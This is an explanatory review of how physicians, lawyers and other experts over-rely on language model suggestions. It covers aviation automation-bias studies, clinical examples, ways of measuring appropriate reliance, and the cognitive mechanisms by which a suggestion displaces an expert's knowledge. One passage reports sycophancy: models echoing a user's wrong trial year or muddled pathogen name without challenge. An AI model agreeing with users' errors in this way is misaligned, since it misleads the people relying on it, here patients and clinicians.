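# Over-reliance on language model suggestions in expert work

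## What over-reliance is and how language models changed it

Over-reliance on a language model means accepting its output when it is wrong, or using the model to make a decision that should not be left to it. A language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text in reply to text; ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Physicians, lawyers, analysts and other experts now use these models for advice, and they sometimes accept a wrong suggestion that they knew enough to correct.

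Suppose a physician is treating a urinary infection in a patient who also takes methotrexate for arthritis. The physician knows that trimethoprim, a common antibiotic for such infections, can dangerously suppress the bone marrow of a patient on methotrexate. On her own, she would choose a different drug. Instead, she describes the infection to a language model, which returns a plan with trimethoprim, a dose, a duration and a follow-up date. The plan reads well but doesn't mention methotrexate, and she signs it.

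Her mistake is an example of knowledge displacement, which means failing to apply relevant knowledge that one has, and would have applied unaided, because a suggestion was present. She knew enough about drug interactions to lecture on them, so more teaching would not have helped. A trainee who had never heard of the interaction might sign the same plan and do the same harm, but the suggestion would not have displaced any knowledge. Nobody can observe in a single case what a person would have done unaided, so researchers have to compare people who see a suggestion with people who do not.

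### The vocabulary

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as something people do, unlike trust, which is something they feel. Either can occur without the other. A programmer may have doubts about a model and still paste in its code because the deadline is tonight. If the code has a security hole that she had the expertise to spot, she has over-relied on the model despite her doubts.

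Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which people reject or ignore the model's output when it is right and their own answer is wrong. It can come from overconfidence, memories of the machine's past errors or a general discomfort with automation. Psychologists call the habit of discounting good automated advice "algorithm aversion". Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the model is wrong. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious can therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

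Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows the bias if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction. They also distinguish a weak form, in which people never consult contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway.

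The distinction also applies to the physician, although her contrary evidence is in her memory and not on a dial. She may not have thought of the interaction, or she may have thought of it and assumed that the plan already allowed for it. The prescription is the same either way, but a simple reminder would probably help only if she hadn't thought of the interaction.

Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system too little. Researchers also divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses something because the system did not point it out.

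### From the cockpit to the clinic

These terms come largely from aviation research. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published a study comparing cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of the two.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were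 always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

The aided students missed about 41% of the six events that came without a prompt, while students who flew by the instruments alone missed 3%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the aided students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

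Students with the aid still did better overall, which retellings of the experiment tend to omit. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because their gains on the 88 ordinary events outweighed their losses on the 12 faulty ones. An average score can therefore hide over-reliance. By a rough calculation from Skitka's averages, the aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per ordinary event and reduced them by about 0.5 per faulty event, so the advantage would disappear once roughly a fifth of events were faulty. This assumes that people would follow a worse aid just as often, which they might not.

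The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but the students' average guesses were 81% and 82%. They had also heard a warning, yet they still made errors by following the aid.

The laboratory subjects were students, and reading a gauge takes little expertise, but Aviation Today also described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with professional pilots. Researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, then had the crew-alerting display show a false fire alert. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

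This is about as close as the aviation work comes to showing knowledge displacement. The pilots knew the relevant rule and could state it, but did not act on it. However, the study had no comparison group without the alert. An earlier simulator study, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, comes closer to having one. In that study, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty advice and shut down the wrong engine, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

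Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, combined earlier studies of complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, into one model based on attention. They found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude from their review that bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of only supporting the user's analysis, a finding that matters for language models.

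Medicine had meanwhile adopted clinical decision support, software that warns about prescriptions, interprets tests or suggests diagnoses. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, focused on healthcare, found that wrong advice from such systems raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Later work on clinical tasks also weakened the idea that automation bias comes from handling several tasks at once, as pilots do in a cockpit. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found the bias in people who had only one task to do.

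### What changes when the adviser is a language model

Many more people now work with an automated adviser. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, 30% of workers in the United States were using general-purpose AI in December 2024, and 46% were by the middle of 2025. These figures cover all workers, so they don't show how many physicians or lawyers take advice from a model on a given day. Data by occupation remain scarce, particularly outside the United States.

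Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Bengio and colleagues give no general rate for the bias because its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes research on modern AI-driven workplaces as limited.

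A language model's mistakes can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which physicians reasoned less accurately when a model's suggestions contained deliberate mistakes. It is much less clear whether language models make the problem worse than older aids did, and if so, which of their properties is responsible.

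Incident records do not settle whether language models changed over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents. They found that cases involving over-reliance rose in number as AI spread and remained a sustained share of all reported incidents. This is consistent with more use bringing more errors at a similar rate. But the labels cover every kind of AI system and count any reliance without adequate checking, so they provide little evidence about language models in particular.

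Language models have a much wider scope than Skitka's aid, which handled three kinds of event and whose failure rate anyone could work out. They answer almost any question, but their reliability varies a great deal from one question to the next. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this versatility creates an illusion of universal competence, because good answers in one field lead people to trust answers in another. Researchers have thoroughly documented the uneven reliability. It is reasonable to infer that it affects how much experts rely on the models, but Ibrahim and colleagues offer no experiment that isolates the effect of breadth.

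A language model's prose can also make dangerous advice look just like the sound advice around it. Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, for a plan to manage cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the membranes around the brain, in a patient with HIV. The answer was detailed and orderly, but it recommended starting HIV drugs early, which a clinical trial had shown to increase deaths, and it put medication ahead of draining fluid to relieve pressure on the brain. GPT-4, then the stronger model, reviewed the plan and called it comprehensive. Both models are long out of date, so the example doesn't show how often current ones make such mistakes.

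Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent writing makes clinicians more likely to accept an error, but he found no study that had tested this directly. In one indirectly relevant experiment from his review, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed in some cases to an AI system and in others to a human expert. Diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, so the label "AI" may matter less than the term "automation bias" implies. The experiment did not test the effect of fluency, because the advice was the same in both cases.

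Fluent plans also blur the distinction between errors of commission and errors of omission. In Skitka's simulator these were separate events, because the system gave either a wrong instruction or no prompt at all. The plan in the methotrexate case combines them, since it recommends the wrong drug and leaves out the reason not to give it. Schwartz and colleagues expected clinical language models to produce both kinds of error, such as starting HIV drugs too early (commission) and failing to ask about allergies (omission). The omissions may well be harder to catch, because a plan with one line missing still looks complete. That is also a conjecture about readers, but it would be easy to test.

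A language model's answer depends on how the user asks, whereas a cockpit gauge shows everyone the same value. If the physician leaves methotrexate out of her prompt, the model is unlikely to warn her about it. Models also tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, a tendency called sycophancy. When Schwartz and colleagues gave the wrong year for a published trial, GPT-4 repeated the mistake in its reply but gave the correct year in its reference. When other researchers asked ChatGPT about oral antibiotics after discharge for a bloodstream infection with "*Streptococcus aureus*", a muddled name for *Staphylococcus aureus*, it did not challenge the request.

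These studies tested models, not the people who read their answers. Schwartz and colleagues predict that experts will be slower to question an answer they were hoping for. Their example is a physician who wants to send a patient home early when a model suggests an oral antibiotic that would allow it. The evidence that a model can change its user's opinions is firmer. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions shifted toward those the model suggested. However, the writers were not doing expert work, and because opinions can't be checked against a correct answer, the study could not show whether anyone had accepted an error.

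The newest difference is that a model can act as an agent, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks such as cleaning a dataset, running the analysis and writing up the result. This brings in the other half of the definition of over-reliance, handing over a decision that the model should not make. An analyst who asks a chatbot whether to exclude certain patients from a dataset knows there is a choice to make, but one who receives a finished report from an agent may never learn that the agent made it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which added friction and selective delegation during multi-step work changed how people relied on AI, so design evidently matters. Experts probably miss more errors in a finished piece of work than in a single answer, because there is more to check and less of the reasoning is visible, but for now this claim rests mostly on argument.

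## How to tell over-reliance from sensible trust

Following a good adviser is usually rational, so an expert's agreement with a language model is weak evidence of over-reliance. Suppose an expert and a model answer the same 100 questions separately. Both are right on 65, only the expert is right on 10, only the model is right on 20, and they make the same mistake on the last 5. The expert therefore scores 75 and the model 85. The expert then goes through the questions again with the model's advice and ends up agreeing with it on 97. Of those 97, she had already given the same answer on 70, corrected a mistake of her own on 18, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one on only 9.

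Nobody could pick out those 9 from her final answers alone. Asking her how much she trusts the model wouldn't help much either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, points out that people can report high trust in a system that simply tends to agree with them. For each question, researchers also need to know what the expert would have answered without the advice and whether the advice was right.

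### Finding out what the expert would have done

In most studies, participants answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this design from psychological research on human advisers and applied it to detecting fake hotel reviews. Each of 199 online participants judged whether 16 reviews were genuine, saw an AI system's verdict on each one and could then change their answer. The system was an older kind of text classifier, not a language model. It was generally right about 86% of the time, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong.

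They then dropped every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed. If a person and a classifier both call a review fake, nobody can tell whether the person relied on their own judgment or the classifier's, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes. In the invented example, this rule discards 70 of the 100 questions and leaves the 30 on which the expert had to choose between their own answer and the advice.

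Asking people for their answer both before and after they see the model's suggestion is now close to standard, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did it. But this method has a serious weakness for studying knowledge displacement. A physician who must choose a drug before seeing the model's plan will probably remember why trimethoprim is dangerous with methotrexate, so the study measures whether she abandons knowledge she has already used. It misses the case in which she sees the plan first and never thinks of the interaction, which may well be more common in practice.

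Researchers can instead show the question and the advice together and ask once. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) argue in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* that this can artificially increase over-reliance, because participants have less incentive to engage with a problem when the answer is already on the screen. That is plausible, especially for paid online participants with no stake in the task, but the paper did not test it.

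In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two famously misleading puzzles. Two of the three groups also had ready-made ChatGPT prompts that always returned the right answer. People who could first answer on their own got 66.7% right in the end, compared with 48.8% for people who had the prompts from the start and 33.0% for people with no help. The answer-first group also used about twice as many prompts as the group that had them from the start.

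Asking for a first answer therefore changes behaviour as well as recording it. Participants who were asked for one used the advice more, the opposite of what we would expect if one-stage designs always inflated reliance. However, the advice was never wrong, so the experiment can't show over-reliance in either group. Whether a one-stage design inflates reliance also depends on how experts normally work. If an expert normally opens a chatbot before thinking about the case, a one-stage study is more realistic, and a high rate of over-reliance in it is not an artefact.

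Stating an answer first might also make people stubborn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI system. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the system's (odds ratio 0.58). But confident people may resist advice anyway, so this doesn't show that stating an answer caused the resistance.

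To find out whether advice displaces what people already know, researchers have to compare people with and without advice on questions where the advice was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) includes such a comparison of human raters. When the model was wrong, the odds of a correct label were roughly half as high for raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgments together as for unassisted raters. Raters who saw only its overall judgment also did a little worse than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

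*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) similarly compares people with and without access to AI advice. Access lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, made people more confident, and led them to withhold judgment less often. Incentives for accuracy did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy or restore the willingness to withhold judgment. Studies can easily miss this change in willingness, because most make participants choose between their own answer and the machine's. For an expert, "I don't know yet" is often the right answer, and it leads to another test or a call to a colleague.

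A no-advice group only reveals an average difference, and with experts the groups are often small. Neither design replaces the other.

### Controlling the advice

Comparing how people respond to right and wrong advice can be misleading, because models tend to make mistakes on hard questions, where people are also less sure of themselves. If experts often accept a model's natural errors, the difficulty of the cases may be part of the reason. Researchers avoid this problem by preparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question and randomly choosing which one each participant sees.

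In a study mainly meant to test ways of reducing over-reliance, Bo and colleagues compared participants' answers before and after they saw advice on two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The advice came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and was wrong half the time. Participants got 36.0% right on their own and 46.1% right after seeing the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always followed correct advice and always kept their own correct answers.

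Studies with planted errors can clearly show how people react to a mistake, but not how often mistakes occur in practice. Bo et al. and Schemmer et al. both made half of the advice wrong, far more than an expert would tolerate from a tool in daily use. Participants who notice a few errors may become unusually suspicious, and errors written by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes on its own. Estimating harm in practice requires multiplying the share of wrong suggestions people accept by the model's actual error rate. If people accept 50% of wrong suggestions and a model is wrong in 5% of cases, they will accept a wrong suggestion in about 2.5 cases per 100.

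Some expert decisions have no correct answer to plant an error against. Two statisticians may handle missing data differently, for example, and both may have good reasons. Here researchers can randomise the model's lean, meaning the option it favours when more than one is defensible. Half of the participants get a model that leans toward method A and half get one that leans toward method B. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose A, the lean moved 30 percentage points of the choices. (One such trial belongs with the later evidence from data analysis, consulting, law and grading.)

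This design is good at detecting influence because experts were randomly assigned to see one lean or the other. It does not show that anyone chose badly, since both methods are assumed to be acceptable. Calling the result over-reliance requires a further argument that experts should have chosen for their own reasons. That argument is stronger if the experts can't explain their choice, or if the choice changes the conclusion of the analysis. Adding a group that gets no advice would show whether both leans influenced people or only one did.

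### The reliance formulas

Schemmer and colleagues propose two measures, each a proportion from 0 to 1. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their original answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

In the invented example, the expert followed the model in 90% of the 30 cases where exactly one of them was right. She switched to the model's answer in 18 of the 20 cases where only the model was right, so her relative AI reliance is 0.9. She kept her own answer in 1 of the 10 cases where only she was right, so her relative self-reliance is 0.1. The table compares how many answers she got right with how many she would have got right under other policies.

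| Who was right at first | Cases | Always keeps own answer | Always follows the model | Follows it in 90% of split cases | Always picks the right party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Only the expert | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Only the model | 20 | 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total correct | 100 | 75 | 85 | 84 | 95 |

Her score of 84 is nine points higher than she managed alone, but she abandoned 9 of the 10 correct answers that only she had, and she did slightly worse than the model would have done without her. To beat the model, she must keep her own correct answers more often than she rejects correct advice. She rejects correct advice twice, so she has to keep more than 2 of those 10 answers, a relative self-reliance above 0.2. If she could always tell correct advice from wrong advice, she would score 95.

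Neither measure is informative alone. An expert who switched at random in 90% of disagreements would also get 0.9 and 0.1. A simple check compares how often people switch to right advice with how often they switch to wrong advice. Bo and colleagues use the ratio of these two rates. A ratio of 1, which the expert in the example would have, means that people follow advice equally often whether or not it is right.

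In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants who saw the classifier's verdict without an explanation switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (their relative AI reliance) and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (their relative self-reliance). So they switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but most participants were probably just sticking with their first answer. With explanations, which highlighted the words behind the verdict, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice about 31% of the time, so they distinguished only slightly between the two.

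*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows why both numbers matter. Explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Measuring only relative AI reliance would have made the explanations with examples look like an improvement.

A single combined score can mislead in the same way. If most of a model's advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not measurably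 help people tell good advice from bad.

Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older scoring method that counts people as over-relying if they start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong. By that standard, the expert in the example over-relied 14 times instead of 9, because the 5 shared mistakes count too. Bo and colleagues take a middle position and count a switch from one wrong answer to another. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without knowing how each study defines over-reliance.

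A larger problem for expert work is that 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Someone with no knowledge of a subject rarely has a correct answer to abandon, so these studies contain few opportunities for knowledge displacement. Their formulas should still apply to physicians and lawyers, though the percentages they report may not.

For numerical judgments, such as a dose, a forecast or an award of damages, people can move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

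weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the initial estimate. An expert who first estimates 600, receives advice of 800 and settles on 750 has a weight of 150/200, or 0.75. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure captures influence, but it can't distinguish over-reliance from learning because the formula doesn't include the correct answer. It can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the initial estimate. In a task where people guessed the number of beans in a jar, one estimate changed from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped such outliers.

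Averages of this measure can also mislead. Many of the bean guessers either adopted the advice or ignored it, so an average near 0.5 could describe hardly any of them. The share of answers that counted as reliance also depends on the threshold. For the same answers, it was 79.7% if any movement toward the advice was enough, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely.

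### When deference is rational

The expert who scored 84 could have scored 85 by accepting all of the model's suggestions, so it isn't obvious whether she relied on it too much or too little. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces a contradiction in such cases. A team that scores below the AI alone seems to have relied on it too little, but when researchers count individual mistakes, they often find that most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance.

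Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow an AI's advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is what a perfectly rational person would have, given the information available. Following the AI too often or too rarely causes a "reliance loss", and following it on the wrong occasions causes a "discrimination loss".

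If nothing available to the expert distinguishes the 10 cases that only she has right from the 20 that only the model has right, her best policy is to follow the model in all 30. At 90%, she has then under-relied slightly. If she knows something that would identify all 10, her best policy is to follow the model in 20 of the 30 cases, or 67%, so 90% is much too high. Following the model in 27 of the 30 cases would limit her score to 88, even if she chose those cases perfectly. Of the 11 points she falls short of 95, 7 therefore come from following too often and 4 from choosing the wrong cases.

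So the same behaviour can be too much reliance or too little, depending on what the person knew or could have checked. This seems decisive for how to study expert work, where knowledge like the physician's about methotrexate can identify a case in which to override the model. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if a model's errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow the model when it is better than they are on average and never when it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors follow a pattern that a person can recognise.

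A fair amount of evidence suggests that people using AI do worse than they would by simply deferring to it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences between averages in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

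The results depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something showed a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero (g = 0.19).

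Vaccaro and colleagues contrast experiments on two different tasks, in both of which the AI alone was 73% accurate. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews, and with the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's own score. At classifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, and with the AI they reached 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If this hypothesis is right, it is encouraging for experts, at least where they still outperform the model.

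Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, and used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding is exploratory and may reflect other features of those studies. The studies varied so much that neither average predicts much about a particular profession.

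When the AI is stronger than the person, negative numbers like these are closer to evidence of under-reliance than of over-reliance. In a task with fixed options, someone who always accepts the AI's advice gets the same score as the AI, so a team can score below a stronger AI only by overriding it when it was right. The same applies to a medical trial, described later, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it.

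This is a strong argument for deferring to a better model, but it has limits. It treats all mistakes as equally harmful. In the invented example, the expert scores 75 and the model 85, but her answers alone do less harm than the model's if a mistake on the 10 questions only she has right is more than twice as harmful as a mistake on the 20 only the model has right. The argument also requires her to know that the model is better on her own cases, which she may not be able to learn from an average in a benchmark or trial. A sensible policy of deference will still lead her to accept some wrong answers, and each of these is over-reliance if the term means accepting an error, even if she had no better policy available.

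### Open-ended work and repeated use

All of these measures assume a question, a piece of advice and a final answer, but a lawyer's afternoon of drafting a brief with a model doesn't divide neatly into those steps. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a user may accept a model's argument and reject its recommendation, or keep the structure of a draft and replace the facts. Early suggestions may also shape the user's later questions, so there is no independent initial answer to compare with the final one.

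Some researchers propose measuring how much of a model's text remains in the final version, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph, and tracking this over a whole conversation. They also suggest recording whether people open the sources or ask follow-up questions. These measures can show how much a person used the model, but a lawyer may keep a paragraph unchanged because she checked it and found it correct. To tell over-reliance from sensible trust, researchers still need planted errors or an independent judgment of quality.

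For work without a correct answer, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, counting it as over-reliance when someone relies on the model and doesn't achieve the goal. This is practical, but it makes luck part of the definition, because a patient can do badly on a treatment that was the best choice at the time, and a careless plan can turn out well. The definition would probably work better for averages over many cases than for single decisions.

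Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of over-reliance in people's work. They had 77 participants from two universities solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a GPT-4 chatbot, while a browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers planted plausible false statements in the chatbot's answers and measured over-reliance by how much of this false information ended up in the final work.

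Participants who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start and to edit specific passages after pasting them. Those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, return to the chatbot's answer repeatedly and paste whole sections. Some participants hesitated over a false statement, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it anyway, which suggests that asking the same model to confirm its answer can be a poor check.

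These habits are appealing as signs of over-reliance mainly because a supervisor could watch for them while the work is under way. But the evidence for them is correlational and comes from a young, mostly non-expert group. Liu and colleagues had also told participants to use the chatbot, and set time limits that made it hard to do without. An experienced professional might paste a whole section because she recognises it as correct.

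Most experiments are also short, while experts may use the same tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed the possibility that people change their behaviour as they get used to it. They define several effects that a trial should separate. In an invented example, physicians diagnose 75% of cases correctly if they have never had a tool, 82% when they first use one, and 79% after months of use have made them less careful. If the hospital then switches the tool off, they diagnose only 72% correctly.

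The immediate effect is a gain of 7 points, and the habituation effect is a loss of 3. They add up to the global effect, a gain of 4 points from using the tool throughout compared with never having it. The skilling effect, which is the difference between physicians who lose the tool and those who never had it, is a loss of 3 points. A one-day experiment would measure only the immediate gain of 7 points.

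Many trials randomize, case by case, whether a physician sees the advice. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can give the wrong answer, because the physician's experience with the tool also affects how she handles cases without it. If physicians in such a trial adapted as fully as in the example, the trial would compare 79% with 72% and show a gain of 7 points, nearly twice the true benefit. Wang and Baiocchi propose that some participants always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Their mathematics assumes a tool that recommends one decision and never changes. Many language models don't fit that assumption, but they can produce the same effects. Updating the model mid-trial would make those effects even harder to measure, because users would be adapting to a different tool.

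## How a suggestion keeps an expert from using what they know

The physician in the methotrexate case had the knowledge she needed when a plan appeared on her screen. She may have stopped thinking about other drugs once she saw a plausible one. She may have had a vague doubt and decided it wasn't worth the time to follow up. Or the finished plan may have made her feel she already knew the answer. All of these could be true at once, but they call for different remedies.

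### The first answer narrows the search

Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or number one sees. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Experts anchor too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale let estate agents inspect a house but gave them different asking prices, and agents who saw a higher price valued the house more highly. Researchers have also measured anchoring in pathologists.

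A language model's suggestion is far more informative than a number from a wheel of fortune, so it is sensible for people to shift their answers toward it, but not further than the advice justifies. Estimating a number is also unlike the physician's problem, which was to think of a different drug. A closer parallel is the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set), in which a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one.

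Abraham Luchins demonstrated this effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. His participants solved several problems with the same long method, which was to fill one jug, then pour from it to fill a second jug once and a third jug twice. They later had to measure 20 units with jugs that held 23, 49 and 3. The method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), and most people used it without noticing that 23 − 3 is enough.

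In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed that a familiar solution can keep experts from finding a better one, even in their own field. They asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position that had two. One was smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was shorter but less familiar. Players spotted the smothered mate and often missed the shorter win. When the researchers changed the position so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players of similar strength found the shorter win.

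The players therefore had the skill to find the better move, but the familiar move stopped them from using that skill. Bilalić and his colleagues estimated that this effect reduced experts to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were less susceptible, so expertise gives some protection.

The researchers also tracked players' eye movements. After finding the familiar solution, players said they were looking for a better one, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Simple advice such as "consider the alternatives" may therefore not help, because the players sincerely believed they were already doing so.

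The blocking idea in chess came from the player's own memory, so the finding may not apply directly to language models. I still expect a model's suggestion to have a similar effect when it matches common practice, as trimethoprim for a urinary infection does. An unusual suggestion might block less. It could even help an expert overcome the Einstellung effect when she is stuck on her own first idea.

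### Checking costs effort

Some experts doubt a suggestion but don't pursue the doubt. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats this as a choice in which people weigh the advantages and drawbacks of doing the work against those of relying on the AI. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance varied with how difficult the maze and the AI's explanation were, and with how much money was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, although earlier experiments had suggested that they don't. They argue that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation.

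A simplified version of this account fits in one line. A person checks a suggestion when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting it, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases, a check takes three minutes, and it catches 80% of errors. The expert will catch one error in every 25 checks, at a cost of 75 minutes. That is a bargain if the error is a dangerous prescription and a waste if it is a misplaced comma.

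People have to act on their own guesses about these quantities. If the expert believes that the model is wrong only 1% of the time, she will expect to spend more than six hours checking for each error she catches. Checking also takes her own time, while a missed error mostly harms the patient, so skipping the check can be reasonable for her and bad for the patient.

Better models may make checking look less worthwhile. If experts check 60% of suggestions from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and each check catches 80% of errors, they will accept wrong suggestions in 5.2% of cases. If a new model halves the error rate and they stop checking, they will accept wrong suggestions in 5% of cases, so nearly all of the improvement disappears.

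Experts may also accept a wrong suggestion because rejecting it creates more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, Beck and colleagues (2025) required some participants to correct any AI suggestion they flagged as wrong. These participants engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Experts often face the same arrangement, since accepting a plan may take one click and rejecting it means writing another. The link between favourable attitudes to AI and accepting wrong suggestions is harder to interpret, because the researchers didn't assign those attitudes at random.

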